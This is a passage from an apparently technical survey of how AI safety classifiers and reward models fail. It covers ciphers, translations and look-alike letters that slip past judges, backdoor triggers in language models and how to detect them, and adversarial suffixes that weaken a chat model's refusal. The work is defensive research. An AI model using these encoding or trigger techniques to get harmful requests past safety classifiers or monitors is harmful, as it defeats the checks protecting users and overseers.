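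The antonym figures are approximate because the researchers assumed that an antonym changes the true label, which they say is usually but not always true. They also tried Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, a task much closer to a safety classifier's. Adding toxic words to these comments could fool the models almost every time without any special training, so the researchers could not measure a trade-off.

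### Invariance in chosen directions

If the radius causes the problem, a developer can specify which changes a judge should ignore and which it should notice. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this for reward models with Crome, a method that adds two kinds of artificial pairs to the preference data.

The first kind trains the reward model to respond to the qualities that should matter. A language model lists these qualities for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse while changing the rest as little as possible. The reward model learns to score the better version higher through the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

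The second kind teaches it what to ignore. Crome takes two answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and marks the pair as a tie. Two answers about cakes are equally useless to someone who asked about tax returns, even if one is longer or has neater formatting. For a reward gap Δ between them, the loss is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

This is smallest at Δ = 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at Δ = 2. The developer doesn't have to list the surface features the model should ignore.

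Crome then keeps only the artificial pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. In the main experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the new answers, and the researchers compared Crome with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. These are RewardBench results for Gemma-2-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters. One version compares two answers directly, and the other gives each answer a score:

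| Category | Direct comparison, RRM | Direct comparison, Crome | Scores, RRM | Scores, Crome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 82.5% | 87.8% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Chat | 97.1% | 97.5% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Difficult chat | 71.1% | 72.3% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 74.7% | 87.1% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 87.3% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 95.7% |

The gains in safety are large, and Crome also beat RRM on safety with two other base models. Scores on difficult chat, where the differences between answers are subtle, fell in three of the six comparisons.

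Crome also held up better under harmless changes. The researchers rebuilt *reWordBench* from its description, with 23 kinds of change. The direct-comparison version of Crome did better on 21 of them, but its accuracy still fell by 19.8% relative to the original texts, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of the weakness remained.

Models trained on both changed qualities and ties did better on both benchmarks than models trained only on changed qualities. The researchers also tried paraphrases as ties, but a paraphrase can change the content by accident, and ties that used unrelated questions worked better on RewardBench. Ties in which a worse answer had been rewritten to match the content of a better one did best on *reWordBench*.

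Crome shows that a reward model can become steadier under rewording without losing overall accuracy, which Wu and colleagues' paraphrase training did not achieve. It doesn't show that the model handles negation, because neither benchmark tests negation separately. Rewriting an answer to make it less accurate may sometimes insert a "not", but a developer who cares about nut allergies would do better to add training pairs deliberately, giving "free of nuts" and "not free of nuts" opposite labels and marking "free of nuts" and "free of nuts today" as a tie.

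The pairs for the final test should come from someone other than the designer of the method being tested. Frias tried to repair the drift guard by taking word overlap into account. Its accuracy rose to 75% on the texts he had used to design the repair, but was only 53% on texts from a separate writing session. A model trained to recognise contradictions scored 0.83 on one set of texts and 0.53 on the other, where 0.5 is chance.

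## Tests with ciphers, encodings and translations

A negation flip changes one word of a menu line, while a cipher or translation changes nearly every word, so the edit distance is small for the first failure and large for the second. Much of that difference disappears when both of the texts being compared are encoded.

### One menu line in cipher

The textbook cipher, which *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) uses to test the reasoning of language models, shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, "The cake is full of nuts" becomes

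Wkh fdnh lv ixoo ri qxwv.

Anyone who knows the shift can recover the original exactly, so the line still means the same thing, and its true label for a diner with a nut allergy is still "unsafe". The shift changes all 19 letters and leaves only the five spaces. Using insertions and deletions would not reduce the number of edits, so the edit distance is 19 out of 24 characters, or six out of six words.

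The number of tokens usually changes too, because a tokenizer's vocabulary has few entries for strings like "fdnh". One encoding in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) needed almost eight times as many tokens as plain English.

### What the language model can read

The usual explanation for this failure is that language models learn to read from pretraining data that include many languages and some encoded text, while their safety data are narrower and mostly in English. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) take this explanation from earlier work by Wei and colleagues on chat models. A separate judge has the same gap if its labelled examples are mostly plain English.

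The explanation requires the language model to understand the text, and a request that the model can't read does no harm. Models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, decoded harmless texts only when the encoding was common in pretraining data, according to *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*. The first reasoning models, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, still had significant gaps on *CipherBank*, a set of decryption problems. In *Rashid* (2026), a model could not undo an unknown substitution of letters in an unknown language, even when explicitly instructed to. It kept guessing English when the hidden language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French.

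Reasoning in encoded text seems harder still. *Rashid* cites a 2025 finding by Guo and colleagues that models didn't consistently reason in a simple letter-shift cipher, even when given its rules.

A model can also recover only part of the meaning of an enciphered text. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) gave six models tasks rewritten with a substitution cipher. On all four datasets, the models did slightly better when the substitution was reversible than when it destroyed information. They would not have shown this difference if they had treated the text as noise.

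These results probably understate what a determined user can convey to a model. Newer models may decode more, and a model that can run programs can use them to decode a text.

### Judges that call nearly everything safe

Verma and colleagues provide the most direct test of judges. They converted seven English test sets into 52 other languages and 20 encodings, most of them letter shifts, and ran 12 classifiers on the results. PolyGuard is a classifier trained on 17 languages, and OmniGuard is the researchers' own. These are some of the accuracies:

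| Classifier | Widely used languages | Languages with little training data | Encoded text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82% | 76% | 25% |
| WildGuard | 81% | 44% | 17% |
| DuoGuard | 71% | 46% | 16% |
| PolyGuard | 94% | 79% | 21% |
| AegisGuard (defensive version) | 88% | 76% | 83% |
| OmniGuard | 88% | 86% | 73% |

An accuracy of 21% seems worse than guessing, but the mix of prompts explains it. Five of the seven test sets contain only harmful prompts, and about half the prompts in the other two are harmful. A judge that calls everything safe therefore scores about 14%, and one that calls everything unsafe scores about 86%. If a judge flags a share h of the harmful prompts and a share q of the harmless ones in every set, then

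accuracy = (6h + 1 − q) / 7.

If PolyGuard flags harmless prompts no more often than harmful ones, its score of 21% means it caught only 8% to 10% of the harmful encoded prompts. WildGuard caught about 3%. Eight of the 12 classifiers scored below 22% on encoded text, although two of those flagged almost nothing in any language.

The two high scores in the last column are harder to interpret. AegisGuard could score 83% by flagging 96% of encoded prompts, harmful or not, and OmniGuard could score 73% by flagging 82% of them. Verma and colleagues point out that OmniGuard can be fairly accurate in languages where the underlying model is barely better than chance at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Perhaps the model recognizes the topic of a text without understanding what it says, or OmniGuard flags most text that looks strange. The combined accuracy can't distinguish these explanations.

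A judge that labels every encoded text safe has a sensitivity of 0 on those texts. If a judge flags 3% of them, its verdicts vary almost as little. With the variance version of sensitivity, each position contributes at most 4 · 0.03 · 0.97, or about 0.12, on average to the second judge's sensitivity, out of a maximum of 1.

### Choosing the counterpart

The natural counterpart of an encoded line is the same line in plain English, which is 19 edits away. But suppose that the judge calls every encoded line safe. It is then right about "The cake is free of nuts", which the same cipher turns into

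Wkh fdnh lv iuhh ri qxwv.

This line differs from the encoded "full of nuts" by three characters, just as "free" differs from "full" in plain English. The cipher replaces each letter with exactly one other letter, so two lines in the same cipher always differ by as many characters as their plain versions.

| Counterpart of the encoded "full of nuts" | Edits in characters | Its true label | The judge's fault |
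| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The cake is full of nuts" in plain English | 19 | Unsafe | Over-sharp |
| "The cake is free of nuts" in the same cipher | 3 | Safe | Over-smooth |

The second comparison has the same form as a negation flip. With f fixed at +1, the error function f(x)·g(x) equals g(x), so the error appears or disappears wherever the true label changes. A judge that can't decode a cipher therefore makes this error on the encoded version of every negation flip.

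The failure also covers a very wide range of inputs. Rewording the line, changing the cake to a tart or adding a sentence about the icing doesn't fix it, as long as the line stays in cipher and still mentions nuts. The judge recovers only when enough of the letters are changed back to plain English.

### Encoding one letter at a time

The number of letters that must change to flip the verdict depends on the judge and on the order of the changes. Suppose a judge calls a line unsafe only if "full" and "nuts" are both intact. Encoding the line from left to right flips the verdict at the tenth letter, the "f" of "full". Encoding it from right to left flips the verdict at the first change, when "nuts" becomes "nutv". If the letters change in random order, the verdict flips after an average of (19 + 1)/(8 + 1), or about 2.2, changes, because eight of the line's 19 letters matter. At that point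 most people could still read the line easily.

Whatever order the characters are encoded in, if the judge is right about the plain line and wrong about the fully encoded one, it must go wrong at some step between them. The lines before and after that step differ by one character. So although the fully encoded line is far from the plain one, the failure begins one edit away from a text that the judge gets right, as any failure in text does.

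The ten reward models that Wu and colleagues tested had an average ranking accuracy of 87% on unaltered text. Typing errors in 30% of the words lowered it to 83%. Replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets lowered accuracy, averaged over eight of the models, from 87% to 57%. The altered text looks the same as the original to a person, so the visual distance between them can be zero even when many characters differ.

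Wu and colleagues also encoded whole prompts with a letter shift, explained the cipher to the model and left the two responses in plain English. A shift of 13, which is common in online text, lowered average accuracy from 88% to 66%, and a shift of two lowered it to 62%. The printed example of the shift-of-two prompt describes the shift as 13, which may account for some of the difference. The better response can often look better without the question, so these accuracies don't measure how many prompts the models could read. Results also varied widely between models. One model with 8 billion parameters fell from 92% to 28%, far below chance, so the cipher must have misled it. The three language models that compare two responses directly averaged 80% on the shift of 13, while the seven models that output scores averaged 60%.

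### Accuracy by language

Translation also changes most tokens, but judges perform much better on translations than on ciphers. Translation rarely changes the true label. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) had people label English texts and their translations into 16 languages. Agreement between the majority labels for the originals and the translations was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between individual annotators was much lower, at 0.46.

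The same researchers compared classifiers' performance in English and other languages on two sets of harmful requests, MultiJail and XSafety. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches with the share of flagged texts that are harmful.

| Classifier | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, other languages | XSafety, English | XSafety, other languages |
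| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MD-Judge | 91 | 38 | 69 | 17 |
| DuoGuard | 89 | 42 | 61 | 26 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 83 | 67 | 58 | 22 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80 | 78 | 61 | 26 |
| PolyGuard (7 billion parameters) | 94 | 86 | 72 | 35 |

A classifier can lose almost none of its score when the language changes, or more than half. The low scores on XSafety may be due as much to the test as to the languages. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 classifiers on XSafety, and the best scored only 48.

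One test set contains text that language models wrote directly in 13 language settings, without translation. It shows that wording within a language can matter more than the language. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard caught 44% of the unsafe requests in their simple form but only 4% after a rewrite in the style of an official inquiry. PolyGuard fell from 67% to 21%. The labels follow rules from national AI regulations, which general safety classifiers never learned, so some of these misses reflect a different definition of what is unsafe.

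Each simple unsafe request also has a safe partner, made by changing the request as little as possible. The smallest Llama Guard 3 model flagged 46% of the unsafe requests and 46% of their partners. It therefore showed no ability to tell the two apart, even though its F1 score of 48 might suggest mediocre performance.

The evidence for reward models is older. *M-RewardBench* (2024) translated preference tests into 23 languages. The top ten models' accuracy on the difficult chat questions fell by about 6% on average, a small loss compared with the effect of a letter shift.

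*MrGuard* (2025) measures consistency directly, as the share of prompts that get the same label in English and in another language. Like the share of verdicts unchanged by harmless rewording, this measure doesn't account for whether the labels are correct, so a judge that always answers "safe" gets a perfect score.

Chat models are not always less safe outside English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 combinations of model and settings in ten languages, and 22 of them gave unsafe answers most often in English. These included all 16 combinations based on Grok models, which gave unsafe answers to 22% of English requests and 12% of Bengali ones. GPT models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The researchers found signs that Grok had failed to understand the request in only 2.2% of cases. These models understood the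 requests and often refused them, so a rare language doesn't work like a cipher for them.

### Training on translated and encoded examples

PolyGuard's training data include 1.47 million machine-translated examples and 0.43 million from real conversations in many languages. It reached an F1 score of 87 on its own translated test set, compared with 68 for Llama Guard 3, but part of that lead comes from training and test data with the same origin. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is a fairer check because its training data were translated from a different collection of English examples. It scored 86 on the same test with only 0.8 billion parameters, so training on translations seems to carry over to other people's translations.

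Developers may not need examples in every language. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages into clusters and trains a classifier on translations into 13 of those languages. Verma and colleagues trained OmniGuard on half of their languages and encodings, and it was 82% accurate on the other half. PolyGuard was 75% accurate after further training on the same training half.

This is weaker evidence for ciphers than for languages. The training half contained eight encodings, six of which were letter shifts, and most of the encodings in the test half were letter shifts by other amounts. A shift of three differs much less from a shift of two than a new kind of code would. OmniGuard also uses the activations of the language model it protects, so it can't detect meaning that the model doesn't extract. That limitation matters less because text is also less dangerous when the model doesn't extract its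 meaning.

### Translations and ciphers as sentence vectors

Translations and ciphers are both far from their counterparts in edit distance, but sentence-embedding distance separates them. Verma and colleagues averaged a language model's vectors over all the tokens of a sentence. They then subtracted the average similarity of unrelated sentences from the average similarity of matching ones:

score = average similarity of a sentence and its own translation − average similarity of a sentence and the translation of a different one.

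The subtraction is necessary because the vectors for sentences in a given pair of languages may be similar whatever the sentences mean. If matching pairs average 0.8 and unrelated pairs 0.3, the score is 0.5. If unrelated pairs average 0.78 instead, the score is only 0.02, and the vectors contain almost no information about meaning despite the high similarity of matching pairs.

The score was much lower for encodings than for natural languages. By this measure, "El pastel contiene nueces" is close to "The cake contains nuts", so a judge's failure to catch the Spanish line is sharp. The line in cipher is hardly closer to its original than to an unrelated sentence, so missing it is not a sharp failure. Whether plain and encoded texts produce related activations at some layer is a separate question. The vectors behind the score come from inside a general language model. Encoders trained specifically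 to match translations would probably show an even larger contrast, because their training doesn't reward them for matching a cipher.

A tester can therefore look for failures on translations by searching for texts with similar sentence vectors and different verdicts, but this search would miss failures on ciphers.

### Normalising the text before judging it

One remedy for text a judge can't read is to convert it into a form it can. *Baszta* (2026), a safety classifier for Polish, does this for disguised spelling with a fixed program that replaces look-alike letters with ordinary ones, repairs odd spacing and shortens repeated letters, while leaving web addresses and numbers alone. Its developers disguised 520 prompts in six ways. The disguises changed 8.7% of the classifier's labels without the program and 3.0% with it. With the program, look-alike letters, which did so much damage to reward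 models, no longer changed any labels.

The program only undoes disguises that its developers anticipated. It also doesn't undo one of the six, the removal of Polish accents, because a program can't always determine which accents were there. The classifier's overall score was only about 0.50 even on clean text, so its stable labels weren't always correct.

A defender can deal with letter shifts in a similar way. There are only 25 of them, so the judge can read all 25 decoded versions along with the original and flag the text if any version is unsafe. This takes 26 judgements, or 0.026 seconds at 1,000 texts per second. The wrong versions will rarely cause a false alarm, because the judge labels gibberish as safe. But if each letter can stand for any other, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible alphabets, which is too many to try. Language models also have trouble with these ciphers, at least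 without the key.

For natural languages, the equivalent is to translate the text into English first. This should help a judge such as WildGuard, which scored 81% on widely used languages and 44% on the others, but the judge's accuracy would be limited by the quality of the translation. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a request was in one language than in English, but that a few severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme results. A translator that drops a "not" would give the judge a readable sentence that should get a different label from the original.

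### Flagging text that the judge can't read

A judge could flag a text it can't read as unreadable instead of labelling it "safe" or "unsafe". A perplexity filter of the kind used against adversarial suffixes should detect most encoded text, since strings like "fdnh" ("cake" with each letter shifted by three) are very unlikely. The whole message is improbable, so the signal isn't diluted unless the sender adds a long passage of ordinary text. However, the filter may miss the cipher if its language model was trained on a lot of encoded text and can predict it fairly well.

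The right response to a flagged text depends on who sends such texts. Restaurant customers rarely write in cipher, so rejecting every encoded message would inconvenience almost nobody. AegisGuard may flag nearly all such messages, which would be a reasonable policy for a restaurant. Programmers often send encoded data, so the same policy would block ordinary work on a service for them. Rejecting unfamiliar languages would shut out everyone who speaks them, but a filter built on a multilingual model wouldn't flag most translations, because they are normal text in another language.

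### Judging the answer as well as the request

If someone sends a request in cipher and the model answers in plain English, a judge that reads the answer doesn't need to decode the cipher. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system with one classifier that checks the request and another that checks the answer as the model writes it.

Checking the answer alone fails if the answer is encoded too, or if it looks harmless without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) therefore gives a classifier each part of the answer together with the conversation so far. Human testers found only one attack that worked against this version across many harmful questions, and it took them 100 hours. The test covered attacks in general, so it doesn't give a detection rate for ciphers.

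A defense can also monitor the language model's activations while it writes. To answer an encoded request, the model has to represent the request's meaning in some form, and *TrajGuard* (2026) checks the activations for signs of harmful meaning. It reduced the average success rate of cipher attacks to about 14%. For most kinds of attack, it intervened after 18 to 33 tokens, so the user would already have seen the start of an answer unless the system held it back.

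### Why a search near known examples fails

A tester who makes small edits to known harmful texts won't reach their encoded versions. There are 25¹⁹, or about 4 × 10²⁶, ways to change all 19 letters of "The cake is full of nuts", and only 25 of them shift every letter by the same amount. Starting from an encoded text doesn't help a tester who looks for a change in the verdict, because the judge classifies all the neighbouring texts as safe.

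A tester who already suspects a particular cipher or language can convert an entire labelled test set, including the harmless texts, and run the judge once on each result, without having to search. Reporting results for harmful and harmless texts separately would also show whether a judge like AegisGuard or OmniGuard classifies encoded text by its content or flags it just because it is encoded. But people have to choose the conversions, so this test can't find an encoding that nobody thought to include.

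## Measurements of distance inside the model

A tester who has a network's weights can compare the activations that any two texts produce, even when one is plain English and the other is in an unknown cipher that the tester couldn't reach by editing text. Researchers have looked for traces of all five failures inside models, mostly chat models and other general language models. Only one of the systems below, the safety classifier OmniGuard, is a judge, and none is a reward model.

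### From a jump in reward to a distance

A reward can jump only if the last activation moves by at least the size of the jump divided by the length of w, the vector in the reward formula r = w·h + b. Suppose that adding "marigold" raises the reward of "The cake contains nuts." from −2 to 3, and that w has length 2. The two activations must then be at least 5/2 = 2.5 apart. They are exactly 2.5 apart if the whole movement lies along w, and further apart otherwise. If θ is the angle between the movement and w,

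distance = jump / (‖w‖ · |cos θ|).

At an angle of 60 degrees, the distance is 5. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has a |cos θ| of around 1/64, so raising the reward by the same amount would require moving a distance of about 160 in that direction.

Whenever a reward model's score jumps between two texts, their last activations are therefore far apart along w. A tester learns nothing new from this, because the two rewards already show the jump. Knowing at which layer the texts separate is more useful.

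Both lines end in the same full stop, which has the same embedding in each. Leaving aside any marking of position, the final token's activations are at distance 0 before the first layer. Each layer then adds an update to that token's stream. If the updates at layer ℓ differ by a vector Δ_ℓ, the last activations differ by the sum of these vectors, and so

Σ ‖Δ_ℓ‖ ≥ 2.5.

In a judge with 32 layers, at least one layer must contribute 0.08 or more. (Many models rescale the stream before computing the output, in which case the bound of 2.5 applies to the rescaled activation and the layers' contributions no longer add up exactly.) The separation could build up gradually, or nearly all of it could come from one layer. A tester can find out by measuring the distance after each layer and noting where it first exceeds the distances between harmless rewordings of the same line.

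When the model misses a negation, the activation moves too little along w. Suppose "The cake is free of nuts." gets a reward of 3 and the cut-off for "safe" is 0. With the same w, the activation has to move more than 1.5 against w to change the verdict. If adding "not" moves it 10 at right angles to w but only 0.4 against w, the reward falls to 2.2 and the verdict stays "safe". The two texts are far apart at the last layer, but almost none of that distance affects the score.

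### What a linear probe needs

Many of the studies use a linear probe, a small classifier that reads a label from a network's activations. It computes

p = σ(u·h + c),

where p is the estimated probability of the label, and training chooses the vector u and the number c while leaving the network unchanged. This has the same form as a reward model's output, except that a developer usually trains a reward model's inner layers along with w.

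To train a probe, the tester needs the model's activations and labelled examples of both classes. The tester also has to choose a layer and token position where the information is present. Even then, a linear probe can only distinguish the classes if a flat boundary separates their activations.

Negation shows why the choice of layer matters. Suppose that at one layer, one number in the activation is +1 for "free of nuts" and −1 for "full of nuts", and another is +1 without "not" and −1 with it. The true label is the product of the two numbers, so the safe statements sit at opposite corners of a square. A linear probe at this layer could detect "free" and "not" perfectly, but no straight line separates safe from unsafe, and the best one gets three of the four corners right. The probe can read the true label only after a later layer has combined the two numbers.

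High accuracy on the training examples means little by itself. In a space of d dimensions, a flat boundary can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points, unless the points are arranged unusually. With 4,096 numbers per activation and 200 labelled texts, a probe can therefore fit even random labels perfectly, so the tester has to check it on new texts. These should differ from the training texts in topic and style, because a probe for harm may have learned to detect short commands if most of the harmful training examples were short commands. An accurate probe shows only that the information is available at that layer, not that the network uses it.

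### A trigger's effect from layer to layer

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* compared activations in a backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat for three kinds of prompt: harmless instructions, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger. At layer 1, harmful requests with and without the trigger had very similar activations, and both were far from the harmless prompts. At layers 11 and 21, the triggered requests had moved towards the harmless prompts. By layer 31, they were closer on average, by cosine similarity, to the harmless prompts than to the harmful requests without the trigger. A failure can therefore be sharp when distance is measured in an early layer but not when it is measured in a late one.

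The researchers conclude that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as a harmless one. The activations for triggered harmful requests and harmless prompts may instead be similar because the model is about to answer both, whereas it is about to refuse harmful requests without the trigger. Testing harmless prompts that the model refuses would help to separate these explanations, because their activations should stay near those of the triggered requests only if the similarity reflects harmlessness.

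There is better evidence that some of these activations matter for behaviour. The researchers weakened neurons whose average activation differed strongly between triggered requests and ordinary prompts. Across six open language models, weakening 0.1% of the neurons reduced the attack success rate by more than 95%, while the models kept 97% of their normal performance on average.

The study's other trigger words are weaker evidence than they seem, because all of them were fragments of the planted triggers. In Llama 2, fragments of one made-up word worked on 32% to 66% of harmful requests, compared with 70% for the whole word. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they worked on 6% to 48%, compared with 50% for the whole word. These results fit the experiments with partial triggers, but they don't show that unrelated words have the same effect.

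### Traces around a trigger that nobody knows

All of those comparisons require the tester to know the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a method that doesn't. The tester takes a clean public model and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. Each new prompt x then gets a score,

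s(x) = Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ(x) in the copy − h_ℓ(x) in the suspect‖,

summed over the layers at the prompt's final token. A second version of the score uses cosine distances. Both compare one text in two models, unlike the distances above, which compare two texts in one model. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy never learns the activations that go with it, and the score rises when the trigger appears.

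The method is useful because the score also rises near the trigger. In the main example, a backdoored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Just mentioning the books does not trigger this response. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects and expressed each group's average as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the mean for ordinary prompts. On the cosine version, prompts about Harry Potter in general had a z-score of 6.1, and prompts about an obsession with some other series had 2.7. The absolute distances are tiny, with an average cosine distance of about 0.0017 for all groups and about 0.0040 for the Harry Potter group.

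The researchers tested eight backdoored language models of about 7 billion parameters. The table gives cosine z-scores for prompts that activate the backdoor and for similar prompts that don't:

| What activates the backdoor | Activating prompts | Near misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
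| A claim to work for the government, plus a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| A fixed tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines of Shakespeare around the prompt | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| A fixed string, contest chatbot 3 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| A fixed string, contest chatbot 5 | 95.1 | 5.9 |

The last two models come from the public contest that Rando and colleagues organised. Haselhorst and colleagues count a z-score above 1.645, the top 5% of a normal distribution, as unusual. All eight sets of activating prompts were well above that threshold, but two of the eight sets of near misses were not.

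A cut-off at the top 5% would also flag about 26 of the 518 groups in a clean model, so an auditor can use the scores to choose subjects to investigate but not to prove that a backdoor exists. The scores are less helpful for finding a backdoor triggered by a fixed string, because the string has no neighbours in meaning. In the contest chatbots, groups of harmful requests scored high, but the copies started from a related model with different refusal training, which could have produced some of the gap.

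One language model wrote all 518 groups and rated their relevance, and the researchers deliberately placed a few groups close to the triggers. A large collection of real prompts would be a harder test. An auditor has to train a new copy for every suspect. The score doesn't depend on what the suspect outputs, so the same procedure might work on a safety classifier or reward model, but the researchers tested neither.

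### Features that detect a trigger without controlling it

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of an activation that correspond to a trigger. They used the Gaperon language models, in which the developers had planted harmless backdoors. One fixed phrase at the end of an English prompt makes the model continue in French, and another makes it continue in German.

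The researchers broke each activation down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds an activation x from a long list of learned directions d_j:

x ≈ b + Σ h_j · d_j, with every h_j at least 0 and nearly all of them equal to 0.

Each direction with its strength h_j is called a feature. One of the best autoencoders had 32,768 features, of which about one was active at a time. A feature that is active only on triggered prompts works as a detector for the trigger. Ordinary translation requests served as a control, because a feature for "French comes next" would also be active on them.

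At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features for detection reached F1 scores of about 1.0, the maximum, whether they came from the attention block, the feed-forward block or the residual stream.

The researchers then tested whether the features controlled the behaviour. They either removed a feature by setting h_j to 0 or added its direction to the activations of a prompt without the trigger. Adding features from the stream produced French 89% of the time, compared with at most 2% for features from the attention or feed-forward parts. Removing stream features cut the share of triggered prompts that led to French from 82% to 3%. For German, removal cut the share from 92% to 0%, but adding features almost never produced German in the layer-by-layer tests, possibly because the models had seen very little German in training.

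A feature that only detects the trigger is enough for a developer to block suspicious texts, but repairing the judge requires a feature that controls its behaviour. High detection accuracy doesn't show that a feature does this.

The results also changed with depth. At layer 31, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activity occurred on those prompts. It mostly tracked French output in general, and removing the selected features at that layer did not suppress the switch to French. Earlier work on the same models, which Antoun and colleagues summarise, found that the trigger's signal passes through the middle layers in directions that ordinary language probes don't pick up, so a probe for the wrong property can miss a signal that decides the output.

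An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has a harder task. When the researchers trained autoencoders on text without the trigger phrases, the best features at layer 15 still reached F1 scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. But the researchers needed triggered prompts to identify those features among the many thousands.

### Glitch tokens and the later layers

In *GlitchProber*, the main study of glitch tokens' activations, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B-chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens and classed the 6,425 it failed to repeat as glitch tokens. They then recorded attention weights and feed-forward activations for these tokens and for an equal number of normal ones.

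They compared the two groups at each layer using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which the values in one group must move to match those in the other. For example, the values 1, 2 and 3 are at distance 3 from the values 4, 5 and 6. The distance was largest in layers 19 to 31 of the model's 32. It compares the two groups of prompts as a whole, so it doesn't measure how far a text with one glitch token is from the same text with an ordinary word in its place.

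GlitchProber uses these differences to search a vocabulary. It tests a random 10% of the tokens by asking the model to repeat them, compresses each token's activations to 75 numbers, and trains a classifier on the results. It then runs the classifier on the remaining tokens and asks the model to repeat the ones it flags. On five open models, this took 89 minutes on average, versus almost 27 hours for testing every token. GlitchProber found 64% of the glitch tokens, while GlitchHunter, the earlier method based on clusters of embeddings, found 27%, far less than in its developers' own tests. GlitchProber raised no false alarms because the final repetition test rules them out.

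Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair glitch tokens by pushing their activations towards normal values, which worked for 50% of them. They limited the repair to layers 19 to 28 because including the layers closest to the output made it less effective, even though glitch tokens and normal tokens differed strongly there. As with the language triggers, the layers where a failure is easiest to see aren't necessarily the best ones to change.

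Many of the 6,425 tokens are probably not under-trained, so the rare tokens most likely to confuse a judge may produce activations that differ from the group average.

### A "not" that the model registers and then overrides

Activations show that a model can register a negating word and still answer as if it weren't there. *How Language Models Process Negation* tested six open language models on 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models chose the right answer for only about half of the negated prompts.

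The researchers also measured the gap between the model's scores for the two candidate answers. If "bird" scores 6 higher than the right answer without the negation and 1 higher with it, the negation has moved the gap by 5 in the right direction without changing which answer scores higher. The gap moved in the right direction in 95% to 98% of the pairs. These failures therefore resemble the earlier example in which "not" lowers a reward from 3 to 2.2.

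In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the activation at the last token of the negated phrase. By layer 4, these classifiers detected almost perfectly whether the phrase was negated. Attention around layer 14 then carried the combined meaning of the negated phrase to the end of the prompt. For "not a gas", for example, it raised the scores of words such as "solid". Around layer 17, other attention steps raised the score of the original, wrong answer again.

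To check that the later steps caused the errors, the researchers let the final token attend only to itself and the first token, from a chosen layer onwards. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose from 51% to 68% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45% to 66% in Mistral-7B. Gains across all six models ranged from 8 to 21 percentage points. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best layer for each model using the same prompts on which they report accuracy.

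The two texts differ by only one word, but they are already easy to separate by layer 4 of this model, so the failure comes from how the later layers process that difference. A reward model built on such a language model computes its score from the output of those later layers, and these experiments can't show whether its own training corrects the problem. A developer could test this with little compute by training a linear probe for the true label on each layer. If the probe on a middle layer is more accurate on negated sentences than the reward model is, the reward model is losing information that the middle layer contains.

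### How suffixes move harmfulness and refusal

Studies of adversarial suffixes usually measure movement in one chosen direction. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the refusal direction of a chat model at layer ℓ as

v = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts.

A tester can then compare two texts by their positions along v. For example, if harmful requests averaged 6 and harmless ones averaged 1, a suffix that moved a request from 6 to 2 would take its activation most of the way to the harmless average along v, regardless of any changes in other directions.

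*HARC* (2026) reports that successful attacks on chat models weaken this refusal signal while the model reads the prompt. Different classes of attack also lie in separate regions when harmfulness is plotted against refusal, so a defender might be able to tell a suffix from a persuasive rewrite by the model's activations.

Harmfulness and refusal are different directions in the model's activations, so they need separate measurements, although people often use refusal as a measure of harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) tested this by asking the model to answer "Certainly" if an instruction is harmful. Pushing the activations towards harmfulness made the model switch to "Certainly", but pushing them against the refusal direction did not reverse its assessment of harm. A chat model can thus have a weak refusal signal for a request that it still represents as harmful.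 *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), which studied a different kind of attack on four models, found that a probe still gave harm scores of 0.91 to 0.98 to requests the models complied with.

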